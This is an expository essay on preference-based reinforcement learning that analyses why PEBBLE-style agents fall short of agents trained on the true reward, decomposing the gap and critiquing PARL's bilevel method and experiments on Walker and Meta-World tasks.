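# Why preference-trained agents fall short of agents trained on the true reward: inexact alignment strategies or too little feedback

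## How a preference-trained agent is compared with one that sees the true reward

Preference-based reinforcement learning trains an agent from judgments about which of two pieces of behavior is better. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a reward function gives every moment of behavior a number, and the agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. Many goals are hard to write as a reward function, even when people recognize good behavior on sight. Preference-based learning therefore collects comparisons, fits a reward function to them and trains the agent on that function. Developers of language models use much the same method when they fine-tune on human feedback.

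Researchers mostly test these methods on tasks that already have a reward function. They hide it from the agent, use it to answer the comparisons the agent learns from, and use it again to score the result. They can also train a second agent directly on the hidden function and measure how far the first falls short. The first agent often does worse, and the reason is in dispute. *PARL* (Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues, 2023) attributes the shortfall of the leading methods of the time to "inexact alignment strategies", which roughly means that those methods fit the reward as if the agent's own behavior had no influence on the data. Another possible explanation is that the methods had too few comparisons to learn from. Some errors in a fitted reward may also persist however many comparisons are collected. Distinguishing these explanations first requires a fairly exact picture of how the two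 agents learn and what their scores measure.

### A robot and its teacher

Walker is a simulated two-legged robot that moves in a vertical plane. It belongs to the DeepMind Control Suite, a set of benchmark tasks that *dm_control* (2020) documents. At each time step, the agent receives a state, 24 numbers that describe the robot's posture and motion, and returns an action, 6 numbers between −1 and 1 that drive the joints. The policy, the rule that turns states into actions, is a neural network that outputs a probability distribution over actions.

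In the walking task, the reward at each step lies between 0 and 1 and is higher when the torso is upright and high enough and the robot is moving forward. An episode lasts 1,000 steps, so the return, which is the sum of rewards over an episode, cannot exceed 1,000. *dm_control* notes that a perfect 1,000 is usually out of reach and that a score below 800 is certainly sub-optimal. Training algorithms tend to use a discounted return, in which a reward $k$ steps ahead is multiplied by $\gamma^k$, with $\gamma$ just below 1, but the comparison uses undiscounted sums over episodes. The average true return of a policy $\pi$ is written $J(\pi)$.

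The comparisons are between short stretches of states and actions, called segments, rather than whole episodes. *PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021), which Chakraborty and colleagues later took as a baseline, used 50-step segments on Walker. In its experiments with a human judge, the judge watched each segment as a one-second clip.

In most experiments, though, the judge is a program. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) set the pattern. Besides human contractors, it used a synthetic judge that added up the true reward over each of two clips and immediately chose the clip with the larger total. It also used ordinary reinforcement learning on the true reward as a baseline, and aimed to do nearly as well with much less information. Such a program is now usually called a scripted teacher, and each answered query counts as one label.

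People make mistakes that such a program does not. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, a benchmark for preference-based methods, therefore built teachers with faults, one fault at a time. One teacher flips its answer with probability 0.1. Another gives less weight to the early steps of a segment, as a viewer might who mainly remembers how the clip ended. Other versions skip the query when neither segment is any good, declare a tie when the totals are close, or choose at random with odds that depend on the difference in reward. (The benchmark's name for its error-free teacher is "Oracle", which invites confusion. An oracle policy is something else: a policy that an agent has learned directly from the true reward.)

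### From labels to a reward function

The agent never receives the segment totals, only the labels. To get a reward function out of them, these methods assume the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 that turns scores into the odds of winning a pairwise contest. Let $\hat r$ be the reward model, a neural network that maps a state and an action to a number. The model's probability that the teacher prefers segment $\sigma^1$ to segment $\sigma^0$ is

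$$P[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^0] = \frac{\exp \sum_t \hat r(s_t^1, a_t^1)}{\exp \sum_t \hat r(s_t^0, a_t^0) + \exp \sum_t \hat r(s_t^1, a_t^1)}.$$

The probability depends only on the difference between the two totals. It is one half when the totals are equal, 0.88 for a lead of 2, and 0.993 for a lead of 5. Christiano and colleagues liken this to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other.

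Fitting the reward model is then a classification problem. A label $y$ has two entries: $(1,0)$ if the teacher preferred $\sigma^0$, $(0,1)$ if it preferred $\sigma^1$, and $(0.5,0.5)$ for a tie. The network's parameters move so as to reduce the cross-entropy loss, averaged over all the labels collected so far:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\, y(0)\log P[\sigma^0 \succ \sigma^1] + y(1)\log P[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^0] \,\big].$$

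If the model gave a probability of 0.88 to the segment that the teacher chose, that pair adds about 0.13 to the sum used to compute the average. If the teacher chose the other segment, the pair adds about 2.13, because the penalty is largest when the model is confident and wrong.

Adding the same constant to $\hat r$ at every step changes none of the predictions, because both segments are equally long and the constant cancels. Comparisons therefore determine the reward only up to a constant. This does no harm on Walker, because every episode has the same length and the constant raises all policies' returns equally.

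An error-free teacher does not follow the Bradley-Terry model, because it prefers the higher total reward every time, whether the margin is 20 or 0.01. The model can still fit such a teacher well if all its rewards are multiplied by a large number, as *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) points out. But a single label from this teacher gives no information about the size of the margin. Sizes have to be inferred from many comparisons together, which is one reason to expect a fitted reward to be rough when labels are few.

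### PEBBLE's training loop

At the start of training the policy is random and the robot flails. Two segments of flailing give a teacher little to choose between. PEBBLE therefore spends its first 10,000 steps exploring with no task reward at all. In place of one the agent receives an intrinsic reward,

$$r^{\text{int}}(s_t) = \log \lVert s_t - s_t^k \rVert,$$

where $s_t^k$ is the $k$-th nearest neighbor of the current state among the states the agent has visited so far. States far from anything familiar pay well, so the robot tries out a wide range of postures and movements. Everything it does goes into a replay buffer, a store of past experience in which each entry holds a state, an action, the next state and a reward.

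The preference loop then begins, with a feedback session on Walker every 20,000 steps, or about every 20 episodes. The program draws a large batch of segment pairs from the buffer and keeps those for which the reward model's prediction is closest to 50/50, because their labels are expected to be the most informative. With budgets of 1,400, 700 and 400 labels, the teacher answers 140, 70 and 40 queries per session, respectively. An ensemble of three reward networks then trains on all the labels collected so far, using the cross-entropy loss. A tanh function keeps each network's output between −1 and 1.

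Next, PEBBLE replaces every reward stored in the replay buffer with the one that the new reward model assigns. PEBBLE needs this step because it updates the policy with soft actor-critic, an algorithm that *Soft Actor-Critic* (2018) introduced. As *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications* (2018) explains, the algorithm is off-policy, meaning that it can keep learning from experience that earlier versions of the policy gathered. It trains two kinds of network. The actor is the policy, and the critic, $Q(s,a)$, estimates the return if the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then follows its policy. The algorithm also rewards the policy for entropy, that is, for keeping its actions varied, which helps exploration and stability.

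In each update the critic moves toward the target

$$\hat r + \gamma\, \bar V(s'), \qquad \bar V(s') = \mathbb{E}_{a'}\big[Q(s',a') - \alpha \log \pi(a' \mid s')\big],$$

where $s'$ is the next state and $\alpha$ sets the weight on entropy. The computation of $\bar V$ uses a slowly updated copy of the critic. The actor then shifts probability toward actions with a high $Q$, minimizing the average of $\alpha \log \pi(a \mid s) - Q(s,a)$.

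The reward in the critic's target comes from the buffer. Without relabeling, the critic would learn from a mix of rewards, some from a network trained on 140 labels and others from one trained on 1,400. Christiano and colleagues had handled the changing reward by using on-policy algorithms, which learn only from fresh experience. That is safe but takes a great many steps. Relabeling let Lee and colleagues reuse old experience and keep the efficiency that comes with it.

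After the update, the robot acts with its new policy for another stretch, adding experience to the buffer from which the next session draws its queries. The policy therefore affects which segments the teacher compares, the teacher's labels train the reward model, and the reward model is used to train the next policy. PARL's objection concerns this circular dependence. At 140 queries a session, the budget of 1,400 runs out after ten sessions, or roughly 200,000 steps. From then on the reward model stays fixed, and the robot continues with ordinary reinforcement learning on the reward learned from the labels.

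### Measuring the gap

The reference run also uses soft actor-critic, but trains on the true reward. Lee and colleagues call it an upper bound. That is reasonable to expect but not guaranteed, because an agent trained on the true reward still learns imperfectly and can be outperformed. On eight simulated robotics tasks, Christiano and colleagues found that their agents did slightly better with 1,400 synthetic labels than agents trained on the true reward. They suggest that the learned reward may have been better shaped, because it assigned credit to behavior that usually leads to high reward, which may have made the task easier to learn.

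The alignment gap is the oracle policy's true return minus the preference-trained policy's true return:

$$\text{gap} = J(\pi_{\text{oracle}}) - J(\hat\pi).$$

Lee and colleagues use a ratio instead of the difference in this formula. In B-Pref, the normalized return is the average return of the preference-trained agent divided by that of the agent trained on the true reward. If the agent trained on the true reward scores 960 on Walker and the preference-trained agent scores 760, the gap is 200 and the normalized return is 0.79. The ratio makes results easier to compare across learning algorithms, each of which has its own reference run, but it is only as reliable as that run. For the benchmark's robot-arm tasks, they report success rates instead.

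A method can fall short because it has too few labels or too few environment steps, and the two are easy to confuse. Labels take a person's time, while steps take computing and, in a simulator, usually cost far less. Christiano and colleagues, for example, asked for feedback on less than 1% of their agents' interactions with the environment. The total costs can still be similar. For their Atari experiments, they estimated that 5,000 labels took about five hours of work, or $36 at the US minimum wage, and that the computing cost roughly $25.

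Learning curves normally plot scores against environment steps and give the label budget in the legend. After the last feedback session, the agent takes more steps but gets no new labels, so a flat curve is weak evidence about what more labels would do. B-Pref addresses this by fixing a maximum number of queries, for instance 500, 1,000 or 2,000 on Walker, and comparing scores across budgets.

Machine learning theory has a well-known precedent for separating limits on data from limits on computation. In *The Tradeoffs of Large Scale Learning*, Bottou and Bousquet considered ordinary supervised learning, where a program fits a function to examples. They split its excess error into approximation error (even the best function in the chosen family is imperfect), estimation error (the number of examples is finite) and optimization error (the fitting procedure stops early). The learner has limited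 examples and limited computing time, and the remedy depends on which limit it reaches first.

### Four terms in the gap

A similar split works for the alignment gap, with one extra term because the yardstick is itself a trained agent. It requires three policies besides the two that appear in the experiment:

- $\pi^*$, the optimal policy for the true reward.
- $\pi_\infty$, the best policy for the reward model that the method would reach with unlimited labels. Everything else about the method stays as it is: the network, the loss, the teacher, the way of choosing queries.
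- $\pi_n$, the best policy for the reward model that the method actually reached, with $n$ labels.

"Best" here means best according to the learned reward. The score $J$ always uses the true one. The gap is then

$$-\big[J(\pi^*) - J(\pi_{\text{oracle}})\big] + \big[J(\pi^*) - J(\pi_\infty)\big] + \big[J(\pi_\infty) - J(\pi_n)\big] + \big[J(\pi_n) - J(\hat\pi)\big].$$

The intermediate values cancel, so the equation holds however the agents learn. The first bracket is the oracle policy's shortfall from the optimum. It is subtracted because a weak oracle run makes the gap look smaller. The second is the error that would remain with unlimited labels, the third is the error from having only finitely many, and the last is the learner's failure to fully optimize its learned reward.

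Here is an invented example, with numbers on Walker's scale:

| Policy | True return |
|---|---|
| Optimal policy | 1,000 |
| Oracle policy | 960 |
| Best policy for the unlimited-label reward | 930 |
| Best policy for the finite-label reward | 800 |
| Trained policy | 760 |

The gap of 200 is the sum −40 + 70 + 130 + 40. Unlimited labels, with everything else unchanged, would remove the 130 and leave a gap of 70. Enough extra training on the existing reward model would remove the last 40 and leave 160. With both, the gap would still be 30, because the method converges to a reward that is not quite the true one, which loses 70 points, while the oracle policy is only 40 points below the optimum. If the oracle run had reached only 900, the gap would be 140, even though the preference-trained agent would be no better.

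These sums treat the terms as independent, but in a real run they interact. For example, a better policy produces more informative segments, so extra steps taken before the labels run out can also improve the reward model. The first two brackets cannot be negative, because no policy beats the optimal one, but the last two can. The last term is negative when stopping early gives a better policy than fully optimizing the faulty reward would. If the learner had stopped at a policy worth 850, and full optimization would have led to one worth 800, the last term would be −50 and the gap 110.

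Theorists divide the shortfall similarly, but they usually measure it from an optimal or other fixed competitor policy, so they have no oracle term. *Adversarial Policy Optimization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which studies learning from a fixed dataset, separates the error in estimating the reward from an optimization error and from the regret that accumulates over successive policy updates. *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) includes a separate mismatch term for the reward, equal to the learned reward's error on the competitor policy minus its error on the data. A constant error cancels in that difference, consistent with the earlier point that comparisons determine the reward only up to a constant.

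The closest parallel to the unlimited-label term is in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (2025), which deals with language models. When the policy class is rich enough for the reward models in question, the shortfall from the optimum is at most

$$\max_{y,y'} \big[(r^\star(y) - r^\star(y')) - (r_\phi(y) - r_\phi(y'))\big],$$

where $r^\star$ is the true reward, $r_\phi$ the learned one, and $y$ and $y'$ are two possible responses. This is the worst mistake that the learned reward makes about how much better one response is than another. If the true reward lies outside what the reward model can express, that mistake need not shrink to zero as labels accumulate.

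A shortage of feedback belongs in the third term, and errors that remain however many labels are collected belong in the second. PARL's inexact strategies also belong mainly in the second, because more data doesn't correct a method that fits the wrong objective. But a poor strategy could also enlarge the third term by wasting labels on uninformative segments. In the example, blaming the strategy alone would mean attributing both the 130 and the 70 to it, which would require evidence that a better strategy would have needed fewer labels.

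A plot of the two learning curves cannot supply this evidence because it shows only the total gap. It usually has a line for the oracle policy, here at 960, and a curve for the preference-trained agent that levels off at 760. Suppose the best policy for the unlimited-label reward scored 810 instead of 930. The gap would be −40 + 190 + 10 + 40, still 200, and the plot would look the same, but even unlimited further labels would gain only 10 points. Suppose instead that the unlimited-label figure is 930 and the best policy for the finite-label reward scores 925. The terms are then −40 + 70 + 5 + 165, and the gap comes almost entirely from the learner's failure to exploit a good reward model.

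## The case that the alignment strategy is at fault

Chakraborty and colleagues object to one step in the training loop that PEBBLE and similar methods share. These methods fit the reward model as if the labeled pairs were a fixed dataset, although the pairs came from a policy shaped by an earlier version of the reward model. The researchers argue that this fits the reward model to the wrong objective, which makes the agent fall short of the oracle policy.

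The argument is easiest to follow in economics, close to where it began. In *Aligning Agent Policy with Externalities*, an earlier version of the same paper, Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023) compared designing a reward to setting incentives for someone else's work. In one of their examples, a government chooses tax rates to maximize social welfare, and households then decide how much to work and consume.

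A simpler version with invented numbers shows what can go wrong. Suppose a household earns 1 per hour and works $40(1-x)$ hours at tax rate $x$. At a rate of 60%, it works 16 hours and pays 9.6 in tax. A government that took the 16 hours as fixed would expect another percentage point of tax to bring in 0.16 more. But the household would work less, and revenue would fall by about 0.08. The government's derivative left out the household's response, which was large enough to reverse the sign. Chakraborty and colleagues think preference-based methods leave out the corresponding term when they adjust a reward model.

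### The two-level problem

Let $\nu$ stand for the parameters of the reward model $r_\nu$ and $\theta$ for those of the policy $\pi_\theta$. A trajectory $\tau$ is a run of states and actions (a short segment will do), and $R_\nu(\tau)$ is its total learned reward. The label $y$ is now a single number, 1 if the teacher prefers $\tau_0$ and 0 if the teacher prefers $\tau_1$. Chakraborty and colleagues propose to choose $\nu$ by solving

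$$\max_\nu\; G(\nu) = \mathbb{E}_{(\tau_0,\tau_1,y)\,\sim\,\rho(\cdot\,;\,\theta^*(\nu))}\big[f_\nu(\tau_0,\tau_1,y)\big],$$

$$f_\nu = y\log P_\nu(\tau_0 \succ \tau_1) + (1-y)\log P_\nu(\tau_1 \succ \tau_0),$$

subject to

$$\theta^*(\nu) = \arg\max_\theta V(\nu,\theta), \qquad V(\nu,\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}\Big[\sum_h \gamma^h r_\nu(s_h,a_h)\Big].$$

The lower level is ordinary reinforcement learning, which finds the best policy for the current reward model. The upper level scores the reward model by how well it predicts the teacher's choices, and $f_\nu$ is the cross-entropy loss with its sign reversed. Unlike in PEBBLE, the expectation is taken over $\rho(\cdot\,;\theta^*(\nu))$, the distribution of pairs and labels that arises when the best policy for $r_\nu$ generates the behavior. Changing $\nu$ therefore changes both the model's predictions and the pairs on which it is scored,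 whereas in PEBBLE's loss $\nu$ affects only the predictions.

In a bilevel optimization problem, the objective depends on the solution of another problem. Mathematicians have studied such problems for decades, but mostly with upper-level data from a fixed source. Here the lower-level solution generates those data, so Chakraborty and colleagues could not use an existing algorithm unchanged.

### Where the extra gradient term comes from

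Training the reward model by gradient steps requires $\nabla_\nu G$. Written as a sum over all possible pairs and labels, $G$ is $\sum \rho\, f_\nu$, and both factors depend on $\nu$. The product rule gives

$$\nabla_\nu G = \sum \rho\,\nabla_\nu f_\nu + \sum f_\nu\,\nabla_\nu \rho = \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\nu f_\nu\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[f_\nu\,\nabla_\nu \log\rho\big],$$

where the last step uses the identity $\nabla\rho = \rho\,\nabla\log\rho$ to turn the second sum back into an average that a program can estimate from samples.

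The average of $\nabla_\nu f_\nu$ is the usual likelihood term. Under the Bradley-Terry model it simplifies to

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(y - P_\nu(\tau_0 \succ \tau_1)\big)\big(\nabla_\nu R_\nu(\tau_0) - \nabla_\nu R_\nu(\tau_1)\big)\Big].$$

If the model gave $\tau_0$ a probability of 0.88 and the teacher chose $\tau_0$, the leading factor is 0.12 and the model changes a little. If the teacher chose $\tau_1$ instead, the factor is −0.88 and the model changes a lot, in the other direction. PEBBLE already follows a gradient of this form, though it averages over its stored labels.

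The other average is the one that a method loses by treating its data as fixed. The probability of a labeled pair is a product of several things: the starting states, the physics of the simulator, the policy's choices of action, and the teacher's answer once the pair is on the screen. Of these only the policy's choices depend on $\nu$. The logarithm turns the product into a sum, the rest drops out, and what remains is

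$$\nabla_\nu \log\rho = \sum_{i=0,1}\sum_h \nabla_\nu \log \pi_{\theta^*(\nu)}(a^i_h \mid s^i_h).$$

Chakraborty and colleagues call the quantity being summed the score-function term. It measures how much more or less likely the best policy would be to take a given action if the reward model changed slightly. By the chain rule, it equals $\nabla_\nu\theta^*(\nu)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$, evaluated at $\theta = \theta^*(\nu)$. The second factor is routine to compute, but the first describes how the best policy changes with the reward, and there is no formula for $\theta^*$ to differentiate.

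Implicit differentiation gets around this. At the best policy the gradient of $V$ with respect to $\theta$ is zero, and this holds for every $\nu$:

$$\nabla_\theta V(\nu,\theta^*(\nu)) = 0.$$

The left side therefore stays at zero as $\nu$ varies, so its derivative with respect to $\nu$ is zero too:

$$\nabla^2_{\nu,\theta}V + \nabla_\nu\theta^*(\nu)\,\nabla^2_\theta V = 0, \qquad\text{hence}\qquad \nabla_\nu\theta^*(\nu) = -\nabla^2_{\nu,\theta}V\,\big(\nabla^2_\theta V\big)^{-1}.$$

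A case with one parameter at each level illustrates the formula. Let $\theta$ be the robot's walking speed and $\nu$ the learned reward per unit of speed, with a penalty for effort, so that $V = \nu\theta - 2\theta^2$. The best speed is $\nu/4$, so each extra unit of $\nu$ raises it by $1/4$. The formula gives the same answer without solving for the best speed, because the mixed derivative is 1, the second derivative in $\theta$ is −4, and $-1 \times (-4)^{-1} = 1/4$.

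With neural networks, the second derivative becomes a matrix, the Hessian, and the method needs its inverse. According to their appendix, Chakraborty and colleagues used networks with 1,024 units per layer on the DeepMind tasks. The connection between two such layers has about a million weights, so the Hessian for that connection alone has about a trillion entries. In practice, that is too large to compute or invert directly, but software can approximate its effect. Later work avoids the inverse, for example with the penalty formulation in *Principled Penalty-Based Methods for Bilevel Reinforcement Learning and RLHF*.

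What would the extra term do to the robot? The value of $f_\nu$ is a log-probability: −0.13 for a pair where the model gave 0.88 to the teacher's choice, −0.69 for a pair it regarded as a coin toss. Suppose the robot can walk or hop, that the model predicts comparisons between walks at the −0.13 level, and that comparisons between hops are coin tosses. Suppose also that raising $\nu$ shifts the behavior toward hopping, so that the share of hopping pairs grows at a rate of 0.5 per unit of $\nu$. The extra term is then $0.5 \times (-0.69 + 0.13) = -0.28$. If the usual term happened to be +0.10, the full gradient would be −0.18, and PEBBLE and PARL would move $\nu$ in opposite directions. (The extra term steers the agent toward behavior whose comparisons the reward model finds easy to predict, and it is far from obvious that this leads to the true reward.)

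### A-PARL and its convergence theorem

A-PARL, the algorithm that Chakraborty and colleagues built on this gradient, has two nested loops. The inner loop holds the reward model fixed and takes $K$ policy gradient steps, estimating the gradient for each from a new batch of $N$ trajectories. The resulting parameters $\theta^K$ stand in for the unknown optimum $\theta^*$. The outer loop then evaluates the full gradient at $\theta^K$, with the usual term, the score-function term and the Hessian inverse, and takes one step on the reward parameters. The algorithm repeats this whole process, including the inner loop, $T$ times.

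The published algorithm subtracts the upper-level gradient, although the stated aim is to maximize $G$, so an implementer would have to correct the sign. The mismatch is a slip in sign convention, since the convergence analysis recasts both levels as minimization.

The other detail matters more, because it can give the Hessian the wrong sign. The published formula averages the second derivatives of $\log\pi$, weighted by reward, but omits the product of the first derivatives with themselves. Take an agent that chooses between two actions worth 1 and 0, and picks the better one with probability $p = 1/(1+e^{-\theta})$. Its expected reward is $p$, and the second derivative of $p$ is $p(1-p)(1-2p)$. At $p = 0.2$ this is 0.096, but the published formula gives −0.032. The discrepancy shrinks as $p$ approaches 1, so it would have little effect on a well-trained agent in this example, but a handful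 of policy steps may not bring the agent that close.

The paper's theoretical result concerns how fast this procedure settles down. Under four assumptions, most of them about smoothness, the squared gradient of the upper objective, averaged over the $T$ reward updates, is at most a constant divided by $T$:

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t}\big\lVert \nabla_\nu G(\nu_t,\theta^*(\nu_t))\big\rVert^2 \;\le\; \frac{C}{T}.$$

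In the proof, each reward update improves $G$ by at least a multiple of the squared gradient, minus a penalty for using $\theta^K$ instead of $\theta^*$. The wrong policy generates the wrong trajectories and gives the wrong second derivatives, and Chakraborty and colleagues show that both errors shrink with the distance between $\theta^K$ and $\theta^*$. Each inner step multiplies the bound on the squared distance by some factor $\eta < 1$. They let the inner loop grow by one step per reward update, $K = t+1$, so the penalties form a geometric series with a finite sum. The total improvement in $G$ is also finite, so the squared gradients have a finite sum. Dividing this sum by $T$ gives the bound.

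The stated sample complexity is of order $O(1/T)$, but $T$ counts reward updates in the proof, and the inner loop of policy updates gets longer with each one. A thousand reward updates take 500,500 policy updates. In terms of the number of policy updates $N$, the rate is closer to $1/\sqrt{N}$.

$T$ also doesn't count labels. Chakraborty and colleagues assume access to exact gradients. They note that these are unavailable in practice, and they expect standard techniques to extend the analysis to estimated gradients. An exact gradient averages over every pair that the policy could generate and every answer that the teacher could give, which amounts to an unlimited supply of labels. The current theorem therefore can't show whether a method with 1,400 labels has too few.

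The convergence result doesn't bound the alignment gap either. It shows that the gradient of a likelihood goes to zero, and it doesn't involve the true return $J$. A small gradient means that the procedure has reached a nearly flat spot, which might be a local optimum or a saddle point. An extreme example, which no sensible program would start from, is a reward network whose weights are all zero. It gives every segment the same total, and the gradient of the likelihood is zero there too, though the network has learned nothing.

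One of the four assumptions is also hard to reconcile with the problem as stated. It requires a unique best policy where the gradient is zero and the Hessian has no zero eigenvalues. The two-action agent above does not meet this requirement, because its expected reward keeps rising toward 1 as $\theta$ grows but never reaches it, so there is no finite $\theta^*$ at which to differentiate. Yet the agent is a softmax policy (probabilities proportional to exponentials of scores), a type that can meet the requirement according to PARL's appendix. Adding an entropy bonus like the one in soft actor-critic would create a finite $\theta^*$, because the agent would lose the bonus by becoming fully deterministic, but the lower level in PARL has no such bonus. I think this is a repairable gap in the theory rather than a reason to reject the idea, but the repair changes the problem the theorem addresses.

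### Stale comparisons and the missing term

The word "inexact" covers two faults, and a method could correct one without the other. Chakraborty and colleagues identify both in earlier formulations. The first is that existing methods average the upper objective over whatever pairs they have stored, when they should average it over pairs from the best policy for the current reward. The second is that they omit the score-function term.

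PEBBLE's comparisons are stale. With a budget of 1,400 labels, its reward model trains on all 1,400 after the tenth feedback session, and at least 1,260 of them concern behavior from before the latest stretch of training. The reward model may have learned from the agent's early flailing that an upright torso is good, but trained on few comparisons between a stable walk and a fast one. The mismatch can only grow after the tenth session, because the policy keeps changing and no new labels are added. Chakraborty and colleagues describe this kind of drift, writing that existing methods set the agent's initial course but "do not offer ongoing assurance of the agent's behavior". However, a shortage of labels would produce the same drift, since PEBBLE stops collecting them only because its budget has run out.

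Others have blamed mismatched data without appealing to a missing gradient. In *Joint Demonstration and Preference Learning Improves Policy Alignment with Human Feedback*, Li, Zeng and colleagues (2024) criticize the usual practice of training language models in stages, fitting the reward model first and then the policy. They argue that this leaves the reward model and the policy with different distributions and makes poor use of the data.

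Querying the teacher about the current policy's behavior, and giving old labels less weight or none, would fix staleness without second derivatives. But if PEBBLE discarded all labels except those from its latest session, it would fit each reward model to 140 comparisons instead of up to 1,400. A strategy that is exact in this respect therefore needs more labels to reach the same precision, so the dispute over whether the strategy is wrong or the labels are too few is partly about how to allocate a fixed number of queries.

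The missing term is different because fresh labels cannot supply it, however many are collected. Even if every comparison were of the current policy's behavior, a program that held those comparisons fixed while adjusting $\nu$ would follow only the usual likelihood gradient. Estimating the missing term requires more computation but, in principle, no extra labels, since the same labeled pairs can be used to estimate both parts of the gradient.

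### The experiments

The first evidence is a plot of true return in which PEBBLE's curve stays well below the dotted line for the oracle policy. Chakraborty and colleagues attribute this gap to inexact alignment strategies. The plot shows the gap, but their explanation for it rests on their argument about the objective.

Their main comparison is better evidence because they changed the strategy and observed the result. They ran A-PARL, PEBBLE and PEBBLE+SURF on three tasks, trained an agent on the true reward for reference, and averaged the true return over five random seeds. The tasks were Walker and two from Meta-World, a set of 50 simulated table-top tasks for a robot arm. In those two, Door Open and Button Press, the program moves the door or button to a random new position. SURF (Park et al., 2022) adds unlabeled data to PEBBLE's training and enlarges the labeled set with altered copies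 of its segments.

A-PARL did best of the three methods and came close to the oracle. Chakraborty and colleagues report that it reduced the samples required to solve a task by up to 63%. The samples appear to be environment steps, so at best a task that otherwise takes a million steps would take 370,000. That is a large improvement in learning speed, but it is not a reduction in the number of labels, which is what the rival explanation concerns.

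They also checked whether the agents had learned the task or had found a way to collect learned reward without doing it. After half a million steps on Door Open, A-PARL's arm opened the door and PEBBLE's arm got stuck. This confirms that A-PARL's high return came from doing the task, but it doesn't show why PEBBLE failed. PEBBLE may have a bad reward model, or it may just be learning more slowly. One could find out by comparing the rewards that PEBBLE's reward model gives to the stuck behavior and to a successful opening. If the stuck behavior scored higher, the reward model would be at fault, whereas a higher score for the opening would mean that the policy had failed to find behavior that its own reward model favored.

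A-PARL's advantage would be strong evidence that strategy caused PEBBLE's shortfall if the label budgets were known and varied. Chakraborty and colleagues don't state, in the text or the appendices, how many labels the methods received, and they don't describe a test with different numbers. They do say that they used the same hyperparameters for all the methods, including the learning rate and the optimizer, so an equal budget is a reasonable guess.

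Even with equal budgets, the result is consistent with two different situations. Suppose PEBBLE scores 760 on Walker and A-PARL 930, each with 1,400 labels, against an oracle at 960. With 14,000 labels, PEBBLE might also reach 930, which would mean that its strategy was inefficient but that more feedback could close most of the gap. Or PEBBLE might level off at 790, which would mean that the strategy causes a loss more labels can't remove. Only the second situation supports the stronger reading of PARL's claim, and a comparison at a single budget can't distinguish the two. The first is plausible because Lee and colleagues had already reported that PEBBLE matched its oracle on some tasks when it had enough labels.

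The experiments also may have used only part of PARL's gradient. The appendix mentions software libraries for differentiating through a training process, but says Chakraborty and colleagues also used first-order approximations to keep the computation manageable. "First-order" usually means that the program drops or approximates second derivatives. In PARL's gradient, second derivatives appear only in the policy's response to the reward, so a program that dropped them would lose the score-function term and keep only the ordinary likelihood gradient. A milder approximation would keep some of the score-function term. The appendix doesn't specify which approximation they used, or in which runs.

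The experiments, as described, include no version of A-PARL without the score-function term and no version of PEBBLE that queries only current behavior. Either would have helped separate the effect of stale queries from that of the missing term. If PEBBLE with fresh queries had done as well as A-PARL, staleness would explain the difference and computing the Hessian would be unnecessary. If it had done no better than the original PEBBLE, the missing term would look much more important. Without these runs, A-PARL's advantage could come from either correction or from another difference in its update schedule.

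The simulated teacher may also have contributed to the gap. Chakraborty and colleagues say its faults are like those in B-Pref, but they don't give the settings. Random mistakes tend to average out over many labels, whereas a teacher that discounts the early part of every segment consistently biases the reward model in one direction. A better gradient would fit those biased answers more closely.

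The comparison with SURF fits PARL's diagnosis least well. SURF gets more out of a limited number of labels, without adding the score-function term or solving a two-level problem, and Chakraborty and colleagues acknowledge that it significantly improves PEBBLE's performance. To keep the comparison fair, they limited SURF's augmentation and pseudo-labels (labels that the reward model itself assigns to unlabeled pairs), and they write that more and better augmentation could improve it significantly further. They saw a larger effect on the DeepMind tasks, which include Walker, than on Meta-World. If PEBBLE improves when it gets more out of its labels, at least part of its shortfall probably came from having too few of them, though some of SURF's benefit might come from pseudo-labels on recent behavior, which would make the data less stale.

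## The case that there is too little feedback

A reward model trained on 1,400 labels learns from very little information. If the teacher never declares a tie, each label carries at most one bit, so all of them together carry at most 1,400 bits. If each query compares two 50-step segments, the teacher sees at most 140,000 steps of behavior. An oracle policy that trains for a million steps receives a numerical reward at every step, so the preference-trained agent will probably lag behind at least sometimes. If a shortage of labels is the cause, the agent should catch up once the teacher has answered enough queries, without any change to the training loop.

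### PEBBLE with 400, 700 and 1,400 labels

Lee and colleagues tested this two years before PARL appeared. They ran PEBBLE with 400, 700 and 1,400 labels on the simulated robots Walker, Cheetah and Quadruped. They repeated each setting ten times and plotted the mean and standard deviation of the true return beside those of soft actor-critic trained on the true reward. PEBBLE reached soft actor-critic's performance with 1,400 labels, but they do not claim that it did so with 400 or 700.

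PEBBLE used the same strategy, the one Chakraborty and colleagues object to, at every budget. The staleness of the labels also stayed roughly constant, because on Walker every budget ran out after ten feedback sessions. The agent with 1,400 labels therefore had more feedback than the agent with 400, but it went just as long without new feedback, and the same share of its labels came from old policies.

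If PEBBLE's strategy caused a large loss that labels couldn't remove, the agent trained with 1,400 labels should have leveled off below the oracle. It didn't, so any such loss on these tasks must have been small enough to be hidden by the variation between runs or by the oracle's own shortfall from the optimum.

Lee and colleagues also matched soft actor-critic on six robot-arm tasks from Meta-World, though with far larger budgets:

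| Tasks | Label budgets | Labels per session | Steps per segment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, Cheetah | 400, 700, 1,400 | 40, 70, 140 | 50 |
| Quadruped | 400, 700, 1,400 | 20, 35, 70 | 50 |
| Drawer Close, Window Open, Door Open, Button Press | 2,500 to 10,000 | 64 | 10 |
| Sweep Into, Drawer Open | 25,000 to 50,000 | 128 | 10 |

Christiano and colleagues estimated that a person could provide about 1,000 labels an hour for their Atari experiments. At that rate, 50,000 labels would take one person 50 hours. Researchers who want to show that a method is practical have good reason to use far fewer, and they may then see a performance gap that more labels would have closed.

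The Meta-World runs are weaker evidence against PARL than the locomotion runs, because the session size in Meta-World stayed fixed as the budget grew. A budget of 2,500 labels ran out after about 94,000 steps, while one of 10,000 lasted for about 375,000. The larger budget therefore also kept the labels up to date for longer, and a defender of PARL could attribute any gain to more recent labels rather than to a larger number of them.

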